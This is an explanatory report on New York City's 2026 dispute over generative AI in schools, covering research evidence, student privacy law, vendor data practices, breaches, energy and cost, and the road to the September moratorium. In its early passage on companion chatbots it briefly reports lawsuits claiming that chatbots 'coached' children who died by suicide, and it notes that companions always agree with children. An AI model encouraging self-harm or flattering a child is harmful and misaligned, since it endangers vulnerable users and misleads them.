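The campaigners also warned that chatbots could damage children's mental health. Their examples mostly involve companion chatbots, not the reading and math programs that schools buy. *Parents Need AI Literacy Lessons, Too. A New Toolkit Aims to Help* (Klein, 2025) reported Common Sense Media's finding that 75 percent of teenagers use AI companions, but only a third of parents know that their children do. Fortune (2026), describing the Brookings report's concern about "artificial intimacy", reported that some teenagers spend nearly 100 minutes a day with personalized chatbots. A companion that always agrees gives a child no practice at settling an argument or coping with being misunderstood.

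The petition mentions lawsuits over children who died by suicide after using chatbots, and says that companies' products "coached" them. The lawsuits are a serious reason to keep such products away from children, but filing a lawsuit does not prove its claims, and individual cases cannot show how common the harm is. AccuTrain's *AI's Risks in Education* reports that in the Brookings research, nearly one in five teachers worried about AI's effect on students' well-being, while only 7 percent of students mentioned emotional harm from chatbots. Teachers may be overestimating the danger, or students may not recognize the harm in themselves.

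The few randomized trials in the Stanford review had more positive results, but they tested adults using chatbots made for support. A well-being app improved resilience and feelings of belonging among 486 American undergraduates over six weeks, with no significant effect on depression, anxiety or stress. In a two-week trial with 134 university students, AI companions increased confidence in social situations. These trials do not show that a companion is safe for a lonely 12-year-old. They also do not show how using AI for schoolwork affects a child's emotions or friendships, which the reviewers say is still largely unknown.

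### Younger children, later years and newer models

The largest gap in the evidence is in the early grades, where researchers have barely started evaluating AI tools. The DOE says on its page for families that generative AI "can interfere with human interaction and hands-on learning" among younger children. This is plausible, since time a six-year-old spends talking to a screen can replace time with classmates. But no study in the Stanford reviews tests it, and results from teenagers, good or bad, may not apply to younger children. Young children have fewer skills to fall back on if they rely on AI, but they are also less able to have a chatbot write an essay. *Artificial Intelligence in K–12 Schools*, by Barnard, Fesler and Loeb, says schools are adopting new AI tools "faster than researchers can evaluate them".

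Long-term effects are just as uncertain. A few studies retested students after a week, and the Brazilian study of business students waited 45 days. None followed children from one school year to the next while they used AI regularly. A small loss in learning could add up if each year's work depends on the last, or disappear once teachers noticed it and changed their assignments. Gains could also grow or disappear over time. Walker and colleagues write that the evidence does not yet show whether AI can produce lasting improvements.

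The models have also changed since these studies. The Turkish trial used GPT-4, and several other studies used the even older GPT-3.5. Much more capable models have since replaced both. Newer models make fewer mistakes in math and can follow a teacher's instructions more closely, which should make them better tutors. They can also complete more of a student's work, more convincingly, which should make offloading more tempting. Schools therefore cannot use the older results to judge how large either effect is now. But the students in Turkey did worse on the exam because they had practiced less of the thinking themselves, not because the model made errors, so a better model would not solve that problem.

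New York could collect some of the missing evidence itself. The DOE is preparing a "limited evaluation plan" for its five AI pilots in high schools. No younger students will take part, so the results will not show whether the city was right to keep generative AI out of the lower grades.

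## Are the objections about privacy, energy and cost sound?

The objections about privacy, energy and cost would matter even if AI tutors taught children well. Privacy is the strongest of the three. State law forbids companies to use students' data to improve their products, but the maker of Amira described doing so in its privacy policy. The DOE also could not say which schools used which software. The energy and cost objections are weaker. Schools would account for a tiny share of data centers' electricity use, and the best-known AI contract would take up a tiny share of the DOE's budget.

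### Education Law 2-d

New York's student privacy law, Education Law 2-d, dates from 2014 and protects information from school records that identifies a student. The law (New York State Senate, *Unauthorized release of personally identifiable information*) bars schools and their vendors from selling this data or using it for marketing. Schools must publish a parents' bill of rights, which also prohibits releasing the data for any commercial purpose.

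State regulators defined a commercial purpose broadly in *Section 121.1* of the New York Codes, Rules and Regulations. The definition includes using student data "to develop, improve or market products or services to students". A company can therefore break the rule by using identifiable data to improve its reading tutor, even if it never sells the data or shows a child an advertisement.

A vendor that receives student data must have a written agreement with the school system, and the DOE must attach this information to it:

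- the only purposes for which the vendor will use the data
- how the vendor will make its subcontractors follow the same rules
- when the agreement ends and what happens to the data then
- how parents can challenge data that is wrong
- where the vendor will store the data and how it will protect it, including whether it will encrypt it

The vendor must also encrypt the data, train the employees who handle it, and get a parent's written consent before giving it to outsiders, unless a court order or the law requires the disclosure.

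The fines are small for a large company. Most first violations carry a fine of up to $1,000. A vendor that fails to report a breach faces a fine of $5,000 or up to $10 per affected person, whichever is greater. The state's chief privacy officer can impose a stronger penalty on vendors that release data illegally, barring them from student data for up to five years.

The law can also cover free software. Under the regulations, a teacher who clicks "I agree" on a website's terms has made a written agreement. So the law may still apply to a free chatbot that hasn't gone through the DOE's privacy review, if it receives student data from a school.

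### How the ERMA review works

The DOE uses ERMA, its review of outside software, to check that vendors meet these requirements. The steps below come from the DOE's policy for families, a staff newsletter from New York City Public Schools (2025), and Chalkbeat's description of the process in 2023:

1. A teacher or principal looks for the product on the DOE's list of approved software.
2. If the product is not there, the principal or another designated staff member works with the vendor to enter a request.
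3. The vendor signs a privacy agreement, explains what data it collects, and fills out questionnaires about its security.
4. The city's Office of Technology and Innovation conducts a review.
5. If the product passes, staff can find it on the list and use it with students.

A DOE spokesperson acknowledged in 2023 that this could take months. Before the DOE tightened enforcement, it largely trusted schools not to use products that hadn't yet passed.

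ERMA covers only privacy and security. The DOE acknowledges that it does not cover "algorithmic bias, equity impact, and instructional effectiveness". A reading tutor could therefore pass even if it often misheard children with Spanish accents or taught children nothing. In March, the DOE expected to add guidelines on bias and effectiveness by June, according to Brooklyn Eagle's *NYC releases guidelines for AI in schools*. In its policy for the 2026–27 school year, the DOE still described these guidelines as future work.

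Haimson thinks the review is weak even on privacy. The Parent Coalition for Student Privacy's *Problems with the NYC Dept. of Education's AI Guidance* (2026) describes it as mostly a series of boxes for vendors to check. Haimson says that she and other members of the DOE's AI working group proposed independent privacy assessments, security audits and tests for bias, and that the DOE rejected them all. The city's technology office does review products, but the DOE still gets much of its information from the vendors' own answers.

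A dispute in Portland, Oregon, shows how misleading such answers can be. In June 2026 Stephanie Engelsman, a school board member, objected to the district's contract for Amira. Someone had checked boxes on a form for data on students' birthplace, disabilities, housing and migrant status, and Engelsman feared that immigration officers could use it to find families. Amy Scholz, Amira's chief operating officer, replied that the company had never received any demographic data from Portland, according to Willamette Week's *AI Company Tells Portland School Board It Does Not Collect Student Data* (2026). She said the form listed what the district could choose to share, but also that Amira never accepted data on disability, housing or migrant status. If she is right, children's privacy was safer than the contract suggested, but the form would have misled anyone who reviewed it about what Amira collected.

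### Do AI companies illegally use student data to improve their products?

In her petition, Haimson wrote that "most AI-enabled programs" use students' personal information for commercial purposes and product improvement, in violation of Education Law 2-d. In the AIM Coalition's March statement, she said only that "some" of the AI products in city schools did so.

Haimson is right about the rule. As the state's chief privacy officer, DeCandia (2023) told schools in the memo *Commercial and Marketing* that their contracts must forbid vendors from using student data to develop or improve products. But Haimson gave no count of products to support the word "most".

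The law also applies only to data that identifies a student and comes from school records. A company that removed all identifying information could probably use the rest. It is less clear whether companies do this, or whether they can do it with a recording of a child's voice.

Amira records children as they read aloud. Its maker, Amira Learning, has given several different accounts of what happens to the recordings. In its undated *Statement on the Security of Student Data AI*, the company wrote that it trained its AI on anonymized student recordings chosen to represent different accents, ages and reading levels.

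Amira Learning wrote in its *Privacy Policy* (2026), dated July 20, that it kept recordings from schools and used them "to improve the AI models supporting our Services". It did not mention anonymizing them first. The policy also listed voice recordings with students' names as examples of sensitive personal information.

Two weeks later, Amira Learning replaced this policy with a version dated August 4. In it, the company wrote that it did not use recordings "directly" to train its models and used only de-identified data. It also wrote that a school district could keep its data out of training by storing audio only briefly or not at all. But in the *Amira Trust Center*, a page of answers that was online in December, the company wrote that storage and training were separate settings and that turning off storage did not stop a district's data from being used to improve the models. A district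 that followed the August policy could therefore have believed it had opted out when it had not.

The company also wrote on that page that, unless a district asks it to keep audio, it never saves practice recordings and deletes recordings from reading tests within 48 hours of scoring them. These protections are much better than those in the July policy, but New York may not have had them.

The July policy described a practice that New York forbids if the recordings could identify children. But the company may have removed identifying details first, or its agreement with the DOE may have banned the practice in New York. In *Amira's Privacy Commitment*, the company says it complies with Education Law 2-d and that an agreement with each district governs student data. Haimson therefore has good evidence against the July policy, but no proof that the company illegally used New York children's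 recordings. The state's chief privacy officer could investigate, because the law lets that official inspect vendors and demand documents.

The company tells parents to send deletion requests to their district because the district "holds the education record", so it would have trouble arguing that the recordings are not school records. Removing a child's name from a recording still leaves the child's voice, which a classmate might recognize. Measurements taken from the sound, such as how long the child paused before a word, would reveal less about the child's identity.

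Other districts had doubts about Amira that summer. In August, the superintendent in Los Alamos, New Mexico, said her schools would pause its use until concerns about its security and accuracy were resolved, Education Week reported.

### Is a child's voice biometric data?

The petition makes a weaker claim about biometric data, measurements of the body or behavior that can identify a person. Haimson wrote that, under state guidance, schools should not let companies collect such data without parents' input, and that Amira does so.

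An order from the New York State Education Department (2023) banned facial recognition in schools but let schools decide whether to use other "biometric identifying technology". They must first consider privacy, civil rights, how well the tool works, and "parental input", but they do not need each parent's consent under the order.

The order probably does not cover Amira. The law behind it, set out in the New York State Senate's *Use of biometric identifying technology in schools*, counts a voice as biometric information, but the restrictions apply to tools that help verify who someone is. Amira listens to how a child reads, and the company says it never makes a voiceprint, a pattern that software can use to recognize a speaker. Student Privacy Compass' *New York Hits Pause on Biometric Technology in Schools* noted that the law was ambiguous about products with biometric features, so a court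 might disagree. Even if the order does not apply, parents can reasonably want a say before a company records their six-year-old.

### The data breaches

Hackers have stolen New York students' data from school software at least twice in recent years. The larger theft was from Illuminate, an online grading platform, in late December 2021 and early January 2022. It affected about 820,000 current and former students, according to Chalkbeat's *State audit slams NYC schools for lack of student data privacy oversight* (2026). The DOE did not notify families until March 25, 2022.

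Haimson wrote in NYC Public School Parents' *Statement on the NYS Comptroller's audit of NYC's Privacy and Security* (2026) that the DOE notified about 380,000 more people in May 2024, seven months after Illuminate had told it about them. The two groups total about 1.2 million people, more than the school system's current enrollment, because they include many former students.

In December 2024 hackers broke into PowerSchool, a student records system. They got the names and birth dates of more than 3,000 students at four city high schools, and the breach also affected 317 staff members. Haimson says the state's chief privacy officer gave her the schools' names on February 3, 2025, but the DOE did not mail letters to those affected until about April 1.

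Neither system was an AI tutor or chatbot, and a moratorium on AI would not have prevented either breach. The breaches matter to the AI debate because the DOE relies on the same review, and on vendors' promises, to protect the data that AI products collect. Haimson also found that PowerSchool's agreement with the DOE committed the company to follow privacy law only when it was "commercially reasonable".

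### The comptroller's audit

On May 4, 2026, state Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli published an audit of how the DOE protected student data from 2020 to 2025. His auditors counted 141 incidents between January 2023 and February 2025, including breaches and accidental releases. Some involved the DOE's own systems. The DOE reported 48 percent of the 141 incidents late to the state and notified families late in about 11 percent, with delays of up to 460 days, according to Government Technology.

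The auditors also found that the DOE had no complete list of the software its schools used. After the PowerSchool breach, officials had to contact schools one by one to find out which had been affected. In a survey by the auditors, 218 of 528 schools reported using at least 70 applications, but it is unclear from Chalkbeat's wording whether this means 70 at each school or 70 in total.

The DOE objected that it vets vendors centrally. The auditors replied that the DOE could approve a product without knowing which schools used it or whether it held sensitive data. Haimson quotes an email in which the DOE's privacy office admitted to a parent, six days before the audit came out, that there was "no Central list" of each school's tools. The DOE agreed to create a way to track the tools.

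Nearly 43,000 DOE employees, about a quarter of the total, had also not completed their annual privacy training. The auditors did not find a direct violation of FERPA, the federal student privacy law.

At a City Council hearing in June, DOE officials struggled to say how many schools used AI products, according to Chalkbeat's *Kamar Samuels asks NYC schools to pause software purchases*. Schools make most software purchases themselves, and the DOE does not always track them. In August, DiNapoli said the city government as a whole still lacked a complete inventory of its AI tools (City & State, 2026).

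The audit supports the campaigners' view that the DOE was not ready to add more products that collect student data. It also shows that the pause they want would be hard to enforce, because the DOE does not know about all the software schools have.

### Electricity and water

To support its environmental claim, the petition quotes MIT researchers' estimate that data centers would use about as much electricity as Japan or Russia by 2026. That date was probably too early. In 2025, the International Energy Agency estimated that data centers had used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5 percent of the world's electricity, and expected them to overtake Japan's current use around 2030. These figures include data center work unrelated to AI.

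Chatbot use in city schools would add very little to electricity demand. If all 900,000 students sent a chatbot 20 requests on each of 180 school days, far more than most would need, they would make 3.24 billion requests a year. Google said in 2025 that a typical text request to Gemini used 0.24 watt-hours, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave a figure of 0.34 for ChatGPT, so 0.3 watt-hours per request is a reasonable starting point. Newer models may use much more when they work through a long problem, so the table also includes far higher figures.

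| Energy per request (assumed) | Total per year | Equivalent in average US homes | Share of data centers' 2024 electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 watt-hours | 1 gigawatt-hour | About 90 | 0.0002% |
| 3 watt-hours | 10 gigawatt-hours | About 900 | 0.002% |
| 30 watt-hours | 97 gigawatt-hours | About 9,000 | 0.02% |

The estimate leaves out the electricity that companies use to train their models, and it does not fit Amira well, which processes speech. But it would have to be too low by a factor of thousands for the city's students to noticeably increase the electricity use of the world's data centers.

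The schools' water use would also be small. Google put its use at 0.26 milliliters per text request. At that rate, the schools would use about 840,000 liters a year, less than New York City uses in half a minute. Google's figure excludes the water that power plants use to make the electricity.

The campaigners' better argument is that the city could set an example. Haimson asked it to use its "purchasing power and moral authority", and Liat Olenick also stressed the size of its school system. If other districts copied New York, they would save more electricity together than the city could alone. But schools are a small part of the demand for AI, and students could keep using chatbots at home.

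Energy use is also not a reason to apply a pause mainly to students, since a teacher's request for a lesson plan uses electricity too. If the city wanted to use its purchasing power to help the climate, it could require AI vendors to disclose their energy and water use, then buy from the most efficient ones. That would put pressure on companies whether or not AI helps children learn.

### Cost

The campaigners would rather spend the money for AI contracts on other needs, such as smaller classes. The DOE's budget is roughly $40 billion a year. The withdrawn Amira contract was worth $1.9 million. Even if the DOE had spent all of that in one year, it would have been less than 0.005 percent of the budget, or about $2 per student.

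That money would not have made classes noticeably smaller. If a teacher costs $125,000 a year in pay and benefits, $1.9 million would pay for 15 teachers, or about one for every hundred schools.

If the DOE paid $1.9 million a year for each of the 38 products it later found to break its AI policy, it would spend about $72 million a year. That is less than 0.2 percent of the budget, but it could pay for nearly 580 teachers, or more than one for every three schools. The real total could be much lower or higher, because prices vary widely. Portland, for example, paid $5,160 for its Amira pilot at ten schools.

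Amira's $1.9 million price is low, but whether it is worth paying depends on how well Amira teaches children to read compared with other help at the same price. If it teaches them nothing, the DOE has wasted the children's time as well as the money. Schools also spend staff hours on training, privacy reviews and letters to families after a breach. The DOE does not always track what schools buy, so it would struggle to add up what it already spends on AI.

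## How did the city's position change between March and August?

In March 2026 the DOE encouraged teachers to explore AI and let students use it with caution. By the end of August it had dropped a plan for an AI-focused high school, asked principals to stop buying software, and said it would write stricter rules for the youngest children.

### Mamdani's campaign position

As a candidate, Mamdani criticized how Eric Adams had brought AI into the schools, but he did not reject the technology. In the summer of 2025 he told business leaders that AI could help put together lesson plans, Touré reported. He later took back some of those remarks and said AI should supplement teachers, not replace them.

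These statements left him free to let teachers plan lessons with AI while keeping it away from children, or to let both use it once he had rules. His only firm promise, in his answers to NYC Kids PAC, was that consultation and guardrails would come before any expansion. In April, Leonie Haimson gave a copy of those answers to Ailish Brady, an education adviser at City Hall, according to Class Size Matters' *News from our anti-AI rally* (2026). Haimson argued that the DOE had broken the promise when it released its AI guidance.

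### The guidance of March 24

The DOE published the guidance ten days after the Manhattan town hall. The 30-page document sorted uses of AI by the colors of a traffic light. These examples come from New York City Public Schools, from a New York Times article in The Star, and from a Daily News article, Government Technology's *NYC Schools Prohibit AI for Grading, Discipline, IEPs*:

| Color | Examples |
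|---|---|
| Red (prohibited) | Grading; decisions about discipline, promotion, graduation or advanced classes; writing education plans for students with disabilities; counseling students or monitoring their behavior |
| Yellow (proceed with caution) | Students' research, exploration and creative projects; sensitive messages from staff |
| Green (approved) | Ideas for lessons and units; teacher training; scheduling; formatting documents; first drafts of routine messages |

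Almost all of these rules were for staff. Students appeared mainly under yellow, and the guidance did not explain what caution meant for them. Suppose a sixth grader asks a chatbot to outline her report on volcanoes. This is research, so her teacher could allow it, but organizing the report may be the skill the teacher wants her to practice. The guidance did not help the teacher decide. It also treated all grades alike and did not cover homework.

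The DOE acknowledged several of these gaps. Officials said they were still writing separate guidance for elementary, middle and high schools, and advice on designing lessons so that AI would support students' thinking and not replace it. They also promised a public list of approved tools and more guidance on academic integrity. All of this was due in a fuller "playbook" in June.

Students, parents and teachers who spoke to Epicenter NYC were mostly frustrated that the document focused on staff. Liat Olenick went further in AFP's *New York City’s rules for AI in schools spark fury* (2026), saying the guidance "didn't limit student use of AI in any way". That is a little unfair, since the guidance told schools to be careful, but it gave no criteria, so the warning was not much of a limit.

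Samuels defended the guidance partly by arguing that students and teachers already used AI. In Gothamist's *NYC schools get AI guidance using red light green light model*, he said AI could help children who had fallen behind in reading and English learners who needed materials at their level.

The two sides also disagreed about whom the DOE had consulted. The DOE said it had worked for a year with an internal task force, a PEP working group on data privacy, and an advisory council of industry leaders, scholars and educators. Thomas Sheppard, a parent leader and former PEP member, said he was pleased that the DOE had "partnered with parents and communities". Haimson, who belonged to a different DOE working group on AI, said in a statement published by Class Size Matters that officials had repeatedly promised her group a chance to comment before releasing the guidance but never provided it.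 Both accounts can be true, because a few parents sat on the committees the DOE listed, while most families saw the guidance only once it was public.

The public then had 45 days, until May 8, to comment. Tara Carrozza, a DOE director, told parents at a meeting that the department had received more than 6,000 comments, 48 percent from educators and 42 percent from parents, according to Chalkbeat. The figures do not show how many comments called for stricter rules.

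### The April 16 rally

Three weeks into the comment period, the coalition rallied in City Hall Park and asked Mamdani to overrule his chancellor. Several speakers were the mayor's political allies. Brad Lander, whom Mamdani had endorsed for Congress, compared letting AI do schoolwork to "sending a robot to the gym to exercise for you". Council Member Alexa Avilés, a democratic socialist who had backed Mamdani, also attended. Alma, an eight-year-old from Brooklyn, asked the mayor why he was trying to make her and her friends use AI if he did not use it himself.

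Alma and Syeda Sara, a ninth grader from Queens, then gave Brady the petition and a letter from Fairplay in which more than 200 organizations and experts asked for a five-year national pause.

Mamdani's spokesperson declined to comment and referred the Daily News to the DOE. DOE press secretary Nicole Brownstein called the March guidance "just the beginning of our work" and said the department was still collecting feedback. Bamberger wrote that the mayor had not indicated that he disagreed with Samuels.

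### The AI high school

At the same time, the DOE was asking the PEP to approve Next Generation Technology High School in Manhattan's financial district. The school would have opened in the fall with about 100 ninth graders and grown to about 450. Students would have studied AI, computer science, robotics and advanced mathematics, and learned to become "ethical users of AI", according to a description quoted in a Times article that The Star republished.

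The school would have selected students partly by their grades. Critics of this practice, known as screening, say it helps keep New York's schools among the most segregated in the country. Gregory Faulkner, the PEP's chair, said he would have voted against the school for this reason.

The DOE also annoyed people by acting as though the panel had already agreed. The application deadline passed before the vote. Faulkner went to a meeting with more than 100 parents while the official in charge was promoting the school at an education conference in San Diego. "That did not go over well," he said in the Daily News article that GovTech republished.

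The panel was due to vote on the school on April 29, along with an unrelated plan for the Upper West Side. Samuels had drawn up that plan as the local superintendent, before he became Chancellor. It would have closed the middle grades at two schools, Manhattan School for Children and the Riverside School for Makers and Artists, and moved a third, the Center School, to give a growing elementary school in the same building more room. Samuels wanted to address falling enrollment at some schools and high demand at others, and to comply with a state limit on class sizes. For months his deputies had told parents that the changes were not negotiable.

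On April 27, Samuels withdrew both the AI school and the Upper West Side plan. He told the Times that he understood parents' concerns about AI's safety and its effect on critical thinking, and wanted to consider the technology "in a very thoughtful way". He said the delay on the Upper West Side would give families more time to be heard. He also admitted that he probably would not have proposed all the changes there at once if he had known he would become Chancellor.

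Panel members thought Samuels lacked the votes, though Mamdani denied that this was the reason. Naveed Hasan, who represents Manhattan parents, said the DOE usually pulls a proposal from the agenda when it expects to lose. Both explanations could be true, since many members opposed the school because of the parents' objections. Samuels indicated that he might return to the idea once the city had a final AI policy.

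Kelly Clancy described the events as a victory in Fairplay's *A week inside New York City parents rise up against AI*, writing that "at the last second, the city blinked."

### The panel meeting of April 29

People who had planned to speak against the school came to the meeting anyway. More than 100 testified over nearly seven hours, and most opposed any AI in the classroom, according to Chalkbeat's *The AI rebellion grows in NYC*. The items up for a vote mainly concerned the budget, school construction and routine contracts.

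Not everyone wanted a moratorium. Julia Nasef, a student member of the panel from Staten Island, said many of her peers found AI helpful for understanding math and science when they used it "intentionally", and she asked for clear guidelines. Hasan, a computer programmer who had supported the AI high school, said he now favored a two-year moratorium. Faulkner was undecided, saying he was "concerned about a moratorium" but did not know enough about the technology, and that the panel had received no briefings on AI research. DOE officials told Chalkbeat that their academic team had shaped the guidance with input from various committees.

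The panel voted on 30 contracts that night, three of them for educational technology. It rejected one, for an Age of Learning program that teaches reading and math to children from prekindergarten through second grade. It approved a $500,000 contract for products from Kaplan, which had recently added AI features to its digital test preparation. Several speakers had objected that a recent breach at Kaplan exposed the personal information of 1.4 million people.

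The DOE did not consider the Age of Learning program an AI product. It described AI as an optional feature that could recommend lessons based on test results with students' identities removed, according to NYC Public School Parents' *Last night at the PEP, we defeated another AI product* (2026). A company representative told the panel that teachers could turn the software off at any time. Haimson, who wrote the post, did not see how a company could personalize lessons without knowing who the children were. A company could do this by giving each child a code number, although someone at the school would have to keep a list matching the numbers to names.

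The panel was not yet enforcing anything like a moratorium. It rejected a program with optional AI but approved a contract with a company that was adding AI to its products. The children's ages may explain the difference, because Age of Learning's program was only for the youngest grades.

### "We missed the mark"

Samuels publicly changed his tone on May 26, at an event at Bank Street College of Education in Manhattan. "We missed the mark," he said of the draft guidance, according to a partial recording that Chalkbeat obtained. He called AI "the most invasive technology that we've seen" and said public feeling about it had shifted "rapidly" since he took office in January.

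He apologized mostly for the DOE's failure to show families that it understood their concerns and deserved to be trusted to protect children. In the parts Chalkbeat quoted, he did not say that any particular rule was wrong, but he said the DOE was "looking very closely" at restricting AI for the youngest students, particularly those aged three to five.

Shael Polakow-Suransky, the college's president and a former deputy chancellor, told Samuels about a Bronx class he had watched use an AI tutor to learn to convert fractions to decimals. He said many students eventually got the right answers, but few understood what they were doing, and the teacher was too busy fixing technical problems to spend much time with any of them. This is only one classroom, but the students' behavior resembles what researchers saw when students in Turkey practiced with a chatbot.

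### The City Council

Twenty-nine of the City Council's 51 members sent Mamdani and Samuels their letter asking for a pause on June 9. Avilés had drafted it with education advocates, Bamberger reported in *Slow down AI rollout in NYC public schools*. The coalition rallied outside City Hall the same day.

The Council members complained that the DOE was expanding AI before it had finished the rules. In the letter, posted by Class Size Matters, they wrote that in a few weeks officials had added dozens of AI products to TeachHub, the DOE's website for teachers. One was Google's Gemini, which they said prompted students as young as third grade to use AI when writing or drawing. If they were right, the DOE's actions in the spring did not match its statements that it was still listening.

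In its reply, the DOE said it had taken "the first step to put initial guardrails in place" earlier in the year and would share more soon. At a budget hearing the day before, Samuels had said that, as the father of young children, he was "super concerned" about screen time. That month, a DOE spokesperson also blamed the Adams administration for moving too fast on AI. The criticism was partly fair, because the DOE had spent a year developing the guidance and Adams was mayor for most of that time. But Samuels had been Chancellor for nearly three months when he released the guidance, and he had praised it.

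Mamdani continued to sidestep questions about a pause, though he supported less screen time, according to News Times' *Majority of New York City Council members urge Mayor Mamdani to pause* (2026). Two weeks later, hundreds of artists, including the photographers Nan Goldin and Laurie Simmons, also appealed to him, Farfan (2026) reported in *Hundreds of Artists Ask NYC Mayor to Ban AI in Schools*.

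DOE officials struggled to answer on June 24 when the Council asked how many schools used AI products, and which ones. They also said the final guidance would not be ready in June. Afterward, the officials surveyed schools on which software they used.

Council Member Eric Dinowitz proposed a more permanent remedy, a bill that would require the DOE to publish how it approves algorithmic tools and to list the approved ones each year with any limits on students' use, according to intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 959* (2026). He also proposed quarterly reports on data breaches, according to American Economic Liberties Project's *Economic Liberties Urges Mamdani, NYC Public Schools to Place Moratorium* (2026). The list would help parents, but it would not tell them which tools their own child's school used.

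### The pause on software purchases

In early July, Samuels emailed principals asking them to stop buying educational software until the DOE finished its AI guidance later in the summer. Chalkbeat called this the most concrete step the city had taken to limit schools' access to AI and educational technology. Brownstein described it as a "necessary pause" that would let the DOE check digital tools for safety and privacy.

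The pause was broader than the moratorium the campaigners wanted because it also covered software without AI, but narrower because it did not stop students from using AI products their schools already had. Samuels exempted software that schools needed to provide legally required services or to open in September.

Many schools have to submit new purchase orders every year for programs they have used for years, including software for grades and attendance. One Manhattan principal, who spoke anonymously, said schools had already planned their budgets and extra help for students, and that "changing direction in July" made this much harder. By late August, with classes due to start on September 10, school leaders said they could not renew their online gradebooks, according to Chalkbeat's *District management*. The city's delay in deciding which software was safe affected these schools even when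 the software had nothing to do with teaching by AI.

### The Oracle vote

On July 28, Mamdani chose 13 new and returning members of the Panel for Educational Policy, replacing the slate he had inherited from Adams. In the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani Announces Appointments to Panel for Educational Policy* (2026), he praised their experience and did not mention AI.

A month later, the new panel failed to approve a $1.65 million contract with the software company Oracle. The contract supported a help center for more than 150,000 DOE employees and an enrollment center that received about 1,000 calls a day. Officials said the contract included no AI tools and warned that rejecting it could disrupt "mission critical" systems. But members' doubts about data privacy and spending on AI kept it from passing, according to Chalkbeat's *AI backlash hits NYC school IT systems*. Some members also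 objected to Oracle itself.

Nine members voted for the contract, six voted against and two abstained, so it fell short of the 13 votes it needed to pass. Mamdani had appointed 13 members, enough to pass it on their own, but at least four of them voted no, abstained or were absent.

The panel approved the contract on September 30, 16 to four with two abstentions, after officials repeated their warnings. Zimmerman (2026), in *Oracle deal wins NYC school board approval*, reported that both abstaining members were Mamdani's appointees. The August vote therefore delayed the contract by about a month. It also showed that distrust of AI could now endanger a purchase that the DOE said included no AI.

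### How much did the protests change?

Samuels provided the best evidence that public pressure mattered when he said in May that feedback from families had changed his view of how people felt about AI. In the same talk, he indicated that stricter rules were coming. *NYC's DOE AI Ban?* (Hidalgo, 2026), from BetaNYC, also credits parents' organizing with forcing the September moratorium.

But the pressure came from many more people than the protesters. The DOE received about twice as many comments on its guidance as the petition had signatures in late May, and nearly half the comments came from educators. The coalition encouraged its supporters to comment, so it deserves credit for some of the comments, but nobody has shown how many.

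The DOE might also have set stricter rules for young children without the protest, because in March it was already writing separate guidance for different grades. But it had not announced a plan to stop software purchases, and it had expected to finish the guidance by June. The campaign and the wider backlash probably had more influence on the changes to purchasing and timing.

The AI high school is a less certain victory for the campaigners. Faulkner opposed its admissions policy, and the DOE had consulted parents poorly. On the same day, Samuels also withdrew the Upper West Side plan, which had nothing to do with AI, so poor consultation alone could have been enough to stop the school. But Faulkner also said that anything with "even a hint of AI" now met strong opposition, and that only a handful of the parents he heard from supported the school. The protests probably made the school's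 defeat more likely.

The PEP had begun to defy the DOE before March 2026. In March 2025 it delayed a $517 million contract for school internet networks after a losing bidder asked for more time, according to Chalkbeat's *NYC education panel holds up $517 million in IT spending* (2025). Haimson described how, that October, it declined to approve three AI contracts after parents, a teacher and a student spoke against them. The panel's independence gave the campaigners a chance to win votes there. But Samuels could order the pause on software purchases without the panel, so its independence does not explain that pause.

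Mamdani's politics are a weaker explanation for the timing. He had been mayor for almost three months when the DOE released its guidance, and his administration then tried to open the AI high school. He probably would not have begun that way if he had taken office determined to restrict AI. But some of the protesters were his allies, and he had promised parents more influence while asking the state to extend his control of the schools. This gave him more reason to give way than a mayor the campaigners had opposed would have had.

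Officials had other reasons to change course. The May audit showed that the DOE did not know what software its schools used, and Brownstein attributed the July pause to concerns about safety and privacy, not learning. Gould (2026) noted in *NYC public schools to ban AI for teaching students below 9th grade* that opposition to AI in schools was also growing nationally. According to Mills Rodrigo, Los Angeles announced its own restrictions in the same week as New York. New York might therefore have eventually adopted some limits without a local campaign.

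It is harder to explain why the limits grew over the summer. In late May, Samuels was thinking mainly about children aged three to five, but the September ban went up to eighth grade. Randi Weingarten's plan for the national teachers' union would have banned student-facing AI only in elementary schools, so the city did not simply copy it. The coalition and the Council majority had asked for a pause in every grade. Eighth grade may have been a compromise between their demand and the city's view that older students needed some experience with AI.

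## What does the September moratorium forbid and allow?

During the 2026–27 school year, New York City students from 2-K, the city's program for two-year-olds, through eighth grade may not use generative AI in school. High school students may use it only in career courses and a few supervised pilots, and companion chatbots are banned in every grade. Mamdani and Samuels announced these rules on September 2, 2026, eight days before classes began. They also announced limits on screen time that apply to software with or without AI.

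### Two-year-olds through eighth grade

The ban applies to nearly 600,000 students and to "all software that uses student-facing generative AI", according to the NYC Mayor's Office. It therefore covers AI features inside reading or math programs as well as separate chatbots. The city planned to switch off the AI features of 38 products and to drop any product whose AI it could not switch off.

The Mayor's Office also wrote in its press release that the policy "eliminates AI use" in these grades. That is too broad, because NYC Public Schools limits the restrictions to generative AI on its policy page for families.

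Mamdani explained the age limit with a comparison to cooking (transcript, NYC Mayor's Office, *Mayor Mamdani Holds Press Conference To Make Education Announcement With Chancellor Samuels*, 2026). He said a six-year-old is too young to slice an onion or use a stove safely, but a 16-year-old is mature enough to learn. The comparison supports having an age limit, but not setting it at the end of eighth grade, since many 13-year-olds can already do some cooking.

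As Hidalgo pointed out, the city announced no lessons about AI for these grades, although Council Member Gale Brewer praised "age-appropriate AI literacy in K–8" in the same press release. The ban is on using the software, so a teacher could presumably still explain to sixth graders how a chatbot works and why it makes mistakes.

The ban on companion chatbots is the only AI restriction that applies in full to every grade. Klein (2026), in *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use. Will Other Districts Follow?*, describes them as chatbots that offer students mental health or emotional support. The Mayor's Office mentioned the ban in one sentence without explaining it, and the DOE left it off its policy page.

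City Hall's claim that the policy was the most expansive of its kind in the country is doubtful, because Los Angeles was blocking generative AI on student devices in all grades, according to the Associated Press' *NYC schools address AI in class* (2026).

### High school

All high school students must complete two 45-minute lessons a year on how AI works, its risks and biases, data privacy, and appropriate uses in school. Students in career courses or pilots also take a longer course on AI.

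Students in career and technical education and similar programs may use the AI tools that the work requires, under a teacher's supervision. The DOE's policy page lists no time limit for this. But Julie Samuels of Tech:NYC asked the city to expand access "beyond one hour per week", so officials may have told her about a limit they did not publish.

Other high school students can use generative AI only through one of five pilots. Any high school may apply for any of them, and the DOE decides case by case. These are the main conditions:

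- No more than 50,000 students may take part, about 17 percent of the city's high schoolers by Chalkbeat's count.
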